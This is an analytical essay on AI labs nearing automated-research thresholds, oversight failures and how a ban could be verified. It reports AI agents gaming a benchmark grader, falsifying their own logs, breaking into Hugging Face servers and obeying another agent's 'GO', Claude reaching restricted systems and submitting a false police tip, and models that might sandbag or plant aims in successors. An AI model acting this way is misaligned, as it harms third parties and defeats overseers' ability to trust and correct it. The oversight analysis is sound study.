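Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast it has effects. A hospital or a court that gets a better model still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

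This is a good argument about the economy, and it gives governments reason to expect more time to adapt to most uses of AI. It is less convincing about the loop, because an AI company needs nobody else's permission to use a new model in its own research. A misaligned model could also escape from the company, or pass on its aims to a successor, before any hospital had bought it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take automated AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and this point does apply inside a lab. If the chasm persists, models might run experiments very quickly while people remain slow to decide which ones matter. METR's estimate is compatible with this view because it covers well-specified tasks. McCandlish understood METR to have concluded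 that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

A system that was mediocre at open-ended research could still improve its successors a great deal if most progress comes from scaling up known methods and fixing what breaks, as Anthropic believes. The sceptics would have better evidence if a lab automated nearly all of its gradable work and its progress then stopped accelerating, but nobody has observed that yet.

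The legal scholar Peter Salib offers a different reason to doubt full RSI. An AI that cared about its own aims would have to worry about alignment too, because a more capable successor might pursue different aims and could overpower the system that built it. Unless the AI could solve alignment, which people have not done, it might prefer not to build the successor.

Salib's argument applies best to a system with lasting aims and the freedom to refuse. Today's models build their successors because people tell them to. A misaligned model might expect the company to build a successor with or without its help, and take part to gain influence over the result. If it could not refuse openly, it might do the research badly or try to plant its own aims in the next model. An AI's fear of its successor could therefore slow the loop and worsen the second danger, inherited misalignment.

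### Findings that would favour each strategy

If Anthropic's pace stayed near double its old rate through 2027 while AI took over more of the work, that would suggest weak feedback. Companies would then have years to respond to a threshold, and annual or six-monthly studies by METR would be frequent enough to detect when it was crossed. If the pace instead reached three or four times the old rate within months, a threshold would have to take effect based on a forecast, because a confirmed measurement would come too late.

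The value of a waiting period depends on how much better each new model is at research than the last, and *TasteVal* gives a first measurement of this. If models' ability to get results from experiments doubles every three months, a 90-day wait would leave a lab using models about half as good at it as those it could otherwise use. The lab would lose much less if the final scores are the better guide, since those hardly change in three months. A company could measure the difference by giving its new and old models the same internal research problems.

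Control measures depend on people who can still follow the work, so they look strongest while AI speeds up research by assisting people. A rise in Anthropic's share of fully autonomous work from its August level of zero would be an early sign that AI was moving beyond assistance. Interpretability depends on how quickly researchers can refit and test their tools compared with how quickly a lab can train the next model. If AI shortened the tool work at least as much as the training, companies could examine every generation without falling behind.

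Evidence of a high *r*, together with growing supplies of chips for experiments, would favour prohibition. A widening gap between unreleased and public models would also favour it, since governments and the public would learn of danger later. The kind of prohibition would depend on what was driving the loop. If Tadepalli is right about computing power, restricting R&D compute would slow progress more directly than a ban on full RSI, which would still allow research directed by people. MIRI's limit on the size of each training run would not be enough by itself, because a lab could still run thousands of small experiments below the limit.

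## What happened as companies neared their thresholds

Anthropic came close to its threshold for automated AI research during 2026 and announced in November that it had reached it. The months in between are the best test so far of whether a company can notice such a threshold in time, describe its position accurately and change course.

### The February survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company believed the model could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of its tests of autonomous work could no longer show this, because its models already scored near the maximum, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

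METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* focuses its criticism on that survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

Anthropic had asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%. The result would have been the same whether all sixteen respondents put the chance at 40% or at 1%, so it couldn't show that they thought the chance was very low.

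The survey's wording also nudged respondents towards a reassuring answer. Anthropic told them it would use the survey to rule the next safety level in or out, then placed the key question in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five people initially gave a higher probability. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and four settled on "unlikely". The fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected to this because it counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure in the messages, though it saw only summaries of them. But when a company follows up only on the worrying answers, the follow-up can only make the result more reassuring.

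The argument itself ruled out only full automation, a gap that a better survey would not have fixed. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress could then accelerate massively without any model replacing the research staff. A milder version of this had happened by the autumn, when METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people.

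METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but the evidence from public use was available only after the release. When METR sent Anthropic its review on 27 April, Anthropic's researchers had been using Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review did not cover, since at least March.

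METR recommended more respondents, finer answer options and neutral wording. It also wanted Anthropic to report earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency. It expected the company to correct its account of the missing answer and wrote a second version of the review on that assumption.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers events up to 15 July. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but was noticeably less confident because its best task-based tests were no longer informative.

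Other measures showed different amounts of progress. Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that it used only internally. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general index of capabilities, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. thezvi suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not bother with many general skills. If so, a company could have a much better AI researcher while its general index hardly moved. This matters because Anthropic's threshold depends on the overall rate of progress.

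Anthropic wrote in its public report in August that leading indicators showed its progress accelerating "by less than a factor of 2". METR later read the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Anthropic's statement was true, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the company was to the threshold of 2 in its policy. KSL reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

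METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that most of the researchers who worked on the question at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR agreed that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe. Nobody could have settled the matter from the benchmark scores, because METR's later estimate of the same trend had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, far wider than the gap between 1.97 and 2. The policy also requires that automation be a substantial cause and that further acceleration look likely, and both are harder to measure than speed.

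### The threshold in the prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. Its position on the threshold changed in a series of documents, mostly legal filings for investors, which Zinner compared:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | It had already missed one in this way; it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
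| 9 November | It did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

METR published its study of Anthropic's pace on 5 November, between the two amended filings. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the findings with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have "already been crossed", as thezvi reports. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded the same day but did not say whether the company had crossed the threshold. He promised a report in the coming weeks on Anthropic's speed of progress and where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

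The filing five days later narrowed the disagreement. Cotra thought the evidence already showed that the threshold had been crossed, while Anthropic relied on what it expected to happen next. Under the policy, the company reaches the threshold if it will "observe or expect" the doubling, so the same plan of logging, security research and alignment assessments applies in either case.

The difference matters more for accountability, because an outsider can test a claim about past progress against benchmark scores. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

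Still, Anthropic was right to use a forecast, since benchmarks confirm a doubling only after the research behind it has ended. It also made the admission nine days before its shares began trading, when investors might have taken it badly. But companies must tell investors about serious risks, so the filing may reflect the rules for selling shares as much as the safety policy. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

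If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to announce this. In that time it finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, according to the dates in The Indian Express. It also released Claude Opus 5.5 and the 5.2 models. A delay that long spans several rounds of the loop, which is a serious weakness in a safeguard meant to act before the loop gets out of control.

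### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which ones depended on redacted material.

Outsiders can check the acceleration in benchmark scores, at least roughly. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and ended up convinced. But outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasons for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and they cannot see the analysis of possible bottlenecks or Anthropic's forecasts for future models. They would need this evidence to judge whether automation caused the doubling and whether a further acceleration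 is likely.

The redactions have also skewed the public argument. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord found progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. Ord's point about the scores is fair, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can tell how well the redacted evidence counters it.

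McCandlish said the details of what drives the acceleration were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off.

The worry about a roadmap is reasonable, because rivals could follow an exact account of what speeds up research. It is less convincing for a forecast of a future model's overall score, because rivals would learn little from it about how to match that score. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who normally make the final decisions under its policy, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to read the full evidence. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena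 Anthropic.

METR's terms have improved in one respect. Anthropic could veto METR's spring review, as well as a lighter review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing from either. For the November studies, METR describes only a right to redact. Anthropic therefore seems to have given up its veto, but it redacted heavily once the evidence became commercially valuable.

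### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The automated "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds close to the company's High level for self-improvement, which describes a capable engineering assistant for every researcher. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That system would reach the Critical level if it were superhuman, but OpenAI would need a convincing way to tell whether it was.

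METR has tested OpenAI's models before release. In 2025 it evaluated whether GPT-5, or models soon to follow, could cause a catastrophic loss of human control. METR had another AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning, and the review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. A model that hides its abilities could stay below any capability threshold indefinitely. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results were misleading, so part of its confidence depended on OpenAI's honesty.

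METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists a similar evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing one model before release can reveal a superhuman research agent, but not whether OpenAI as a whole has reached five times its 2024 pace, which is the other test for Critical. Determining that would take internal data like the data Anthropic gave METR.

Google's "acceleration" level also depends on overall pace. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in during those two months. METR assessed whether agents working inside the companies might set up a rogue deployment, in which they would run outside the developer's control. The assessment concerned misaligned agents, not overall pace, so a reassuring result would not show that Google was below its acceleration level.

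In the pilot, METR reported that, with noted exceptions, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The contrast with November suggests that companies can be fairly open about how they contain their agents but much less open about what makes their research fast, which is the evidence that speed-based thresholds need.

### Revised commitments

NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that Anthropic's 2025 policy called for new protections if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher or accelerate progress too much. In *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform*, Greenblatt objected that the policy treated a middle level of security as enough until models were about to cause dramatic acceleration, which seemed an extremely high bar. Models a little better than an entry-level researcher could already speed up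 research a lot, because they are fast and cheap and exceed people at some narrow skills, so state-backed thieves would have good reason to steal them.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause with published safety goals on which it grades itself. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts that the reasoning was sound and that nobody lied, but finds this more worrying because Anthropic still dropped the promise once it became a disadvantage. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it removed it, but does not claim that money caused the change.

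The July revision is harder to classify. In February Anthropic had asked its staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The July policy sets a far higher bar, which is whether Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers. But the policy also has a detailed test for a doubling in speed, which covers acceleration short of full automation. METR had criticised the February report for missing that possibility.

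thezvi found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable, and takes such thresholds seriously but no longer literally. If a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, thezvi would expect the company to change the rule or find some way around it. If a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, the company would probably act anyway. This may be a fair description of sensible people using their judgement. It is also what if-then commitments were supposed to replace.

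OpenAI began rewriting its framework after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, in July. The attack is strong evidence that the old rules were inadequate. Whether OpenAI has learned from the attack depends on whether the new version would have required it to act sooner.

### Adapting or giving way

Anthropic has changed how it measures its threshold in response to evidence. It started with 16 opinions, and within nine months it had let outsiders examine unreleased models' scores and interview its staff. It then declared the threshold met based on a forecast, although it could have used its newest released model as an excuse to wait.

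Most of the consequences that were meant to follow from crossing the threshold have been weakened or dropped. Anthropic removed its promise to pause well before it might have had to keep it. When it announced that it had crossed the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". Rodriguez wants the company to do what it said it would, including making its security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. But Anthropic's policy recommends that standard for the whole industry, and if it acts alone, the company promises only ambitious security research.

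The notable stops of 2026 had other causes. OpenAI's pauses followed problems with particular models, and Anthropic's April freeze followed a backlog of reviews. Anthropic had also already decided to delay its next pretraining run when it declared the threshold met. The same evidence of acceleration may well have prompted that delay, but the policy did not require it. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume.

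That delay counts against the most cynical reading. In October, thezvi concluded from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Amodei announced two small unilateral steps, the six-week delay and the 14-day waiting period.

The evidence that thresholds work would be stronger if a company stopped valuable research because its policy required it, even with a competitor close behind. Companies could make changes to their threshold definitions easier to trust by judging the same evidence under the old and new definitions and publishing both results.

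Anthropic told investors that it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to UA.News, and it is considering a policy change to preserve human control. A binding rule requiring such control, which outside evaluators could check, would tighten the policy in response to evidence. If Anthropic instead raised the required acceleration from twofold to threefold just after reaching twofold, the change would be hard to see as anything but a retreat.

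## Whether overseers would catch a misaligned AI researcher

A rule that keeps people in control of AI development works only if they notice when a model does something they would have forbidden. Monitoring and interpretability likewise help only if someone sees the warnings and acts on them. Until 2026, most of the evidence came from staged tests. Then OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and their reports show how long the discovery took.

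### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, so that the scores would reflect their full ability. It meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

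Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service, and the notes grew into a message board.

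METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read about the benchmark online and concluded that a grader would study their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags.

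About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim was to learn how the grader worked. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of the company's servers, obtained some private data and copied four private code repositories.

METR concluded that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, then resumed when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part.

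The agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR studied contained false entries. The false entries it found were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were trying to fool an automated grader and wrote openly about it in their reasoning.

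### How OpenAI found out

People at OpenAI saw parts of this behaviour weeks before the attack, as the company's own account and its technical report show:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop |
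| 4–7 July | Agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. Staff found signs of a break-in, closed the gaps they knew of and restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the intrusion |

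The people who led the response on 5 July did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, although colleagues had seen this in May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI had drawn on its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitor it used in the investigation, and a monitor tuned on a known attack usually performs better on that attack than on a new one.

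METR's investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and their agreement with the company did not cover its safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Sol made errors that they did not notice for some time, and METR cannot rule out that it misled them deliberately.

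### Claude on real websites

Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July and discovered that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but omitted a set that it should have included. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in that set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found all four incidents again and nothing else as serious. Across the four incidents, Anthropic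 found that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to cause harm to finish a task.

Less serious cases came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models exploiting a flaw in a server, submitting real forms, reaching restricted data and getting around limits on a web tool. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but submitted the real one when the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

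In the case that drew the most criticism, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, posing as a witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description, though the page described no suspect. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not address submitting forms in general.

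Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder, but the police website marked it as spam, so it never reached an investigator. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, on 28 September, and nine more to tell the police, on 7 October, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone. The delay is more worrying as evidence about oversight because Claude had done nothing to hide the tip.

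### Visible and correctable, or out of control

These cases can be read hopefully, because the models left long records of what they did and why, which the companies could study and use to make changes. In a test it created after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all of the October cases in the company's tests. Anthropic has also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and is fixing or removing training tasks that rewarded models for getting around restrictions.

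The models also show some sign of progress. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the newest Claude model involved in the July cases stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic said even this model went further than it should have.

On a less hopeful reading, oversight failed against models that hid very little. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and let the work continue. Anthropic took about seven months to find a break-in recorded in its own transcripts. The Straits Times reported that Yoshua Bengio told AFP humanity is "losing control" of AI and called this kind of autonomous action the central threat. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

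The second reading fits the record of 2026 better. The companies corrected the problems they found, but only after real harm or a long delay. The successful tests of new safeguards mostly used cases the companies already knew about. The evidence is also selective because it includes only the incidents that someone found. An AI expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects there are more.

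Still, most of these failures had ordinary causes. The monitors were not running, a search left out some files, or staff did not pass on what they knew. Companies can fix such problems fairly quickly, and doing so would make oversight much better at catching careless models. It would remain unclear how well oversight works against a model that tries to avoid detection.

### How misses accumulate

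Even good oversight becomes unreliable if a company has to depend on it many times. If each new model has a dangerous flaw and overseers miss it 5% of the time, the chance of at least one miss in six generations is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

The table shows how this chance grows. The column for 4 generations covers a year with a 90-day waiting period, and the column for 26 covers a year with a 14-day waiting period.

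| Chance of missing each flaw | At least one miss in 4 generations | In 6 generations | In 26 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 15% | 22% | 65% |
| 5% | 19% | 26% | 74% |
| 20% | 59% | 74% | 99.7% |

These figures are too high if dangerous flaws are rare. If only one model in five had one, a 5% miss rate would leave an undetected flaw in 1% of generations, or about a 6% chance of at least one in six generations. Overseers might also catch an inherited flaw when they check the next model. If that second check were independent and also missed 5% of flaws, only 0.25% of flaws would get through both. But a second check adds little if it has the same weakness as the first, or if the flawed model helped to write it.

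The same problem affects companies that use several checks at once. Suppose a monitor and a human reviewer each miss 20 of every 100 flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the reviewer misses 20% of the monitor's 20 misses, so four flaws get past both. If they have exactly the same blind spots, all 20 do. In general,

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

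If the reviewer misses 60% of the flaws that the monitor missed, 12% of all flaws get past both (0.20 × 0.60), three times as many as with independent checks.

Checks often share blind spots because they use the same information. A falsified transcript could fool both a monitor and a person who read it. Two copies of one model may also make the same mistakes because they had the same training. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. In one case, it failed to state explicitly that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive.

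OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal. The July incident supports this advice. The alerts on 27 June and 19 July came from security tools that did not rely on what the models reported about their actions, and Hugging Face had detected the intrusion in its own systems.

### Why research is harder to check than a break-in

A misaligned AI researcher could do serious damage using only the access its job requires, so it need not leave the traces of a break-in, such as new accounts and stolen passwords. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* lists eight routes to catastrophic sabotage that Anthropic considered for Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them could happen during ordinary research work: doing safety research badly, putting flaws in critical code, adding backdoors to help future misaligned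 models, and poisoning training data.

Sabotage of this kind can look like an honest mistake. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the software that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or confused. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains that a company needs to know which, because a simple filter that asks for approval before destructive actions should be enough for a confused model, but a model deliberately undermining its overseers would find a way around it.

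Honest mistakes are also far more common than sabotage, which makes accusations unreliable. Suppose a model makes 10,000 changes to a company's code, of which 200 contain serious honest errors and two contain sabotage. Investigators who judge 95% of these 202 cases correctly would probably catch both acts of sabotage but would also wrongly accuse the model about ten times, so only about one accusation in six would be right. A company that had stopped expensive projects over the first few false alarms might well ignore the next accusation.

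Investigators can learn more about a model's motives by changing its situation and seeing whether it behaves differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, varied 12 factors, including human oversight, in 11 test environments. If a model deletes important messages less often when it is told that people are watching, its behaviour probably depends on whether they would notice. These tests require running the model, which METR could not do after the July attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to be able to run the model in future investigations, and also wants complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to search training data for similar behaviour.

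Good research is hard to recognise too. An ExploitGym flag is either right or wrong, but a disappointing experiment may mean that the idea was bad or that it was badly tested. Wen and colleagues faced this doubt when their agents' method barely helped a production model. A misaligned model could make a promising safety method look just as ineffective by deliberately choosing poor settings.

Repeating experiments would help catch sabotage, but it is expensive. If reviewers repeat one experiment in 20 at random, and repeating a sabotaged experiment always exposes the sabotage, a model that sabotages ten experiments has about a 40% chance of being caught, while one that sabotages only the most important experiment has a 5% chance. Reviewers should therefore always repeat the experiments that matter most, such as those that justify using a new model.

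Finally, an AI researcher may influence the training of its successor, and therefore the behaviour that overseers will later have to judge. Training can also make behaviour worse without any model planning it, as OpenAI found in its investigation. During a training run that contributed to the research model, complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common, and the training rewarded the cheating. OpenAI measured these trends only after the attack. METR did not investigate whether the research model might have gone on to influence public models, for example by producing their training data.

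Models can also pass on the means to misbehave. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next public one, found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents did this without influencing the other model's training, but a misaligned AI researcher whose job was to prepare training data could affect its successor much more directly.

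### Tests of whether oversight is good enough

The most direct test is to plant flaws in real research and count how many the overseers find. Trusted staff, or a model told to commit sabotage, would give code, experiments and training data flaws that look like honest mistakes. The overseers would not know when to expect them, and staff would remove any that the overseers missed. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations* described early tests of whether models could insert subtle bugs, hide abilities, mislead people and undermine monitoring. Those tests used Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, so a company would need to repeat them with a saboteur as capable as its newest model.

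As with interpretability audits, overseers would have to find all of 59 planted flaws to show that they miss fewer than 5%, and all of 299 to show that they miss fewer than 1%. A company that relies on two checks should test both on the same flaws and count how many both miss, because multiplying their separate miss rates would assume that the checks miss flaws independently.

The company must also show that its monitors run wherever its models work. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. An embedded evaluator could test compliance with such a rule by picking runs at random, staging a harmless but forbidden action in each, and checking whether anyone receives an alert.

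Someone must then act quickly enough. On 11 July the agents went from reading files on a Hugging Face server to running code there in about half a day. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unannounced drills would show whether staff do this when the run is valuable and the alert is ambiguous, as it was on 27 June. Some drills should take place at weekends, since 11 July was a Saturday.

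Outsiders should run some of these tests, because a company's own staff may share its assumptions about where problems will arise. METR has already attacked the internal monitoring systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the tests showed that overseers caught obvious misbehaviour but missed subtle flaws in research, a company could still use its models for work whose answers are easy to check. But it should not let the models prepare training data for their successors, or grade those successors, unless people or unrelated models independently repeat the important parts of that work.

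## Whether a ban or a slowdown could be defined, verified and enforced

A company can decide for itself which work to keep away from its models. A government that wants to impose such a limit on everyone has to define what it forbids, detect violations and stop them. Waiting periods and legal thresholds require the same steps, though some are easier than they would be for a ban.

### Where to draw the line

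A law against "AI that improves AI" would ban work that every leading lab does daily. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI doing a growing share of research does not by itself show a self-sustaining loop, and that a definition of autonomous self-improvement has to specify how much people are involved and at which points.

Lawmakers could draw the line by outcome, training computation, type of research or degree of human direction. Each has its own loophole and could catch harmless work:

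| Basis of the rule | Example | A way around it | Harmless work it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No AI research that doubles the pace of progress | Leave the best internal models out of the measurements | A lab recovering from an unusually slow year |
| Training computation | No training run above 10²⁴ operations | Make many small runs, or train a small model on a large one's answers | A very large weather model |
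| Type of research | No work on better training methods for frontier models | Describe the work as safety research | A cheaper way to train medical image models that also suits chatbots |
| Human direction | No training run unless a person chose its purpose | Have a person approve whatever the model suggests | An automatic overnight search for better spam filter settings |

The most exact outcome rule comes from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which borrows the idea of a reproduction number. The number passes 1 when a small gain in AI's research ability adds enough to later research to outweigh the growing difficulty of progress. This is the right concern, but a court could not apply the rule because it depends on the return on research, and estimates of that vary too widely to settle a case. METR was unsure whether Anthropic had crossed even the company's simpler threshold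 of doubled speed. An outcome can reasonably trigger extra safeguards, but it is a poor basis for criminal law because researchers could not know beforehand whether an experiment was illegal.

Developers know the size of a training run before they start it. But a limit on computation would apply whether people or AI did the research, so it would outlaw a large project led entirely by people.

A rule requiring human direction of AI research comes closest to the definition of full recursive self-improvement (RSI), and it would leave ordinary coding help legal. It could list the decisions a person must make, such as choosing the research question and approving the training data. The law would also need a test of understanding, such as a comprehension audit, to stop people from approving a model's plans without reading them. It could exempt small training runs to avoid covering systems such as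 spam filters, but labs might then automate the small experiments in which many new ideas begin.

A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because it depends mainly on which model did the work, which a company's logs can record. The law would still have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research.

### What outsiders can observe

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verification of a limit on computation into three jobs. Inspectors must ensure that monitored chips do only permitted work, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find hidden chips.

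New chips are the easiest to track because TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Hidden chips are much harder to find, especially in small facilities. The table shows what would reveal a facility, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and gives a rough estimate of how long the facility would take to exceed two proposed limits. It measures facility size in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and assumes that each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

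| Chips | What an observer could notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A huge power demand; difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, which satellites can usually spot | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |

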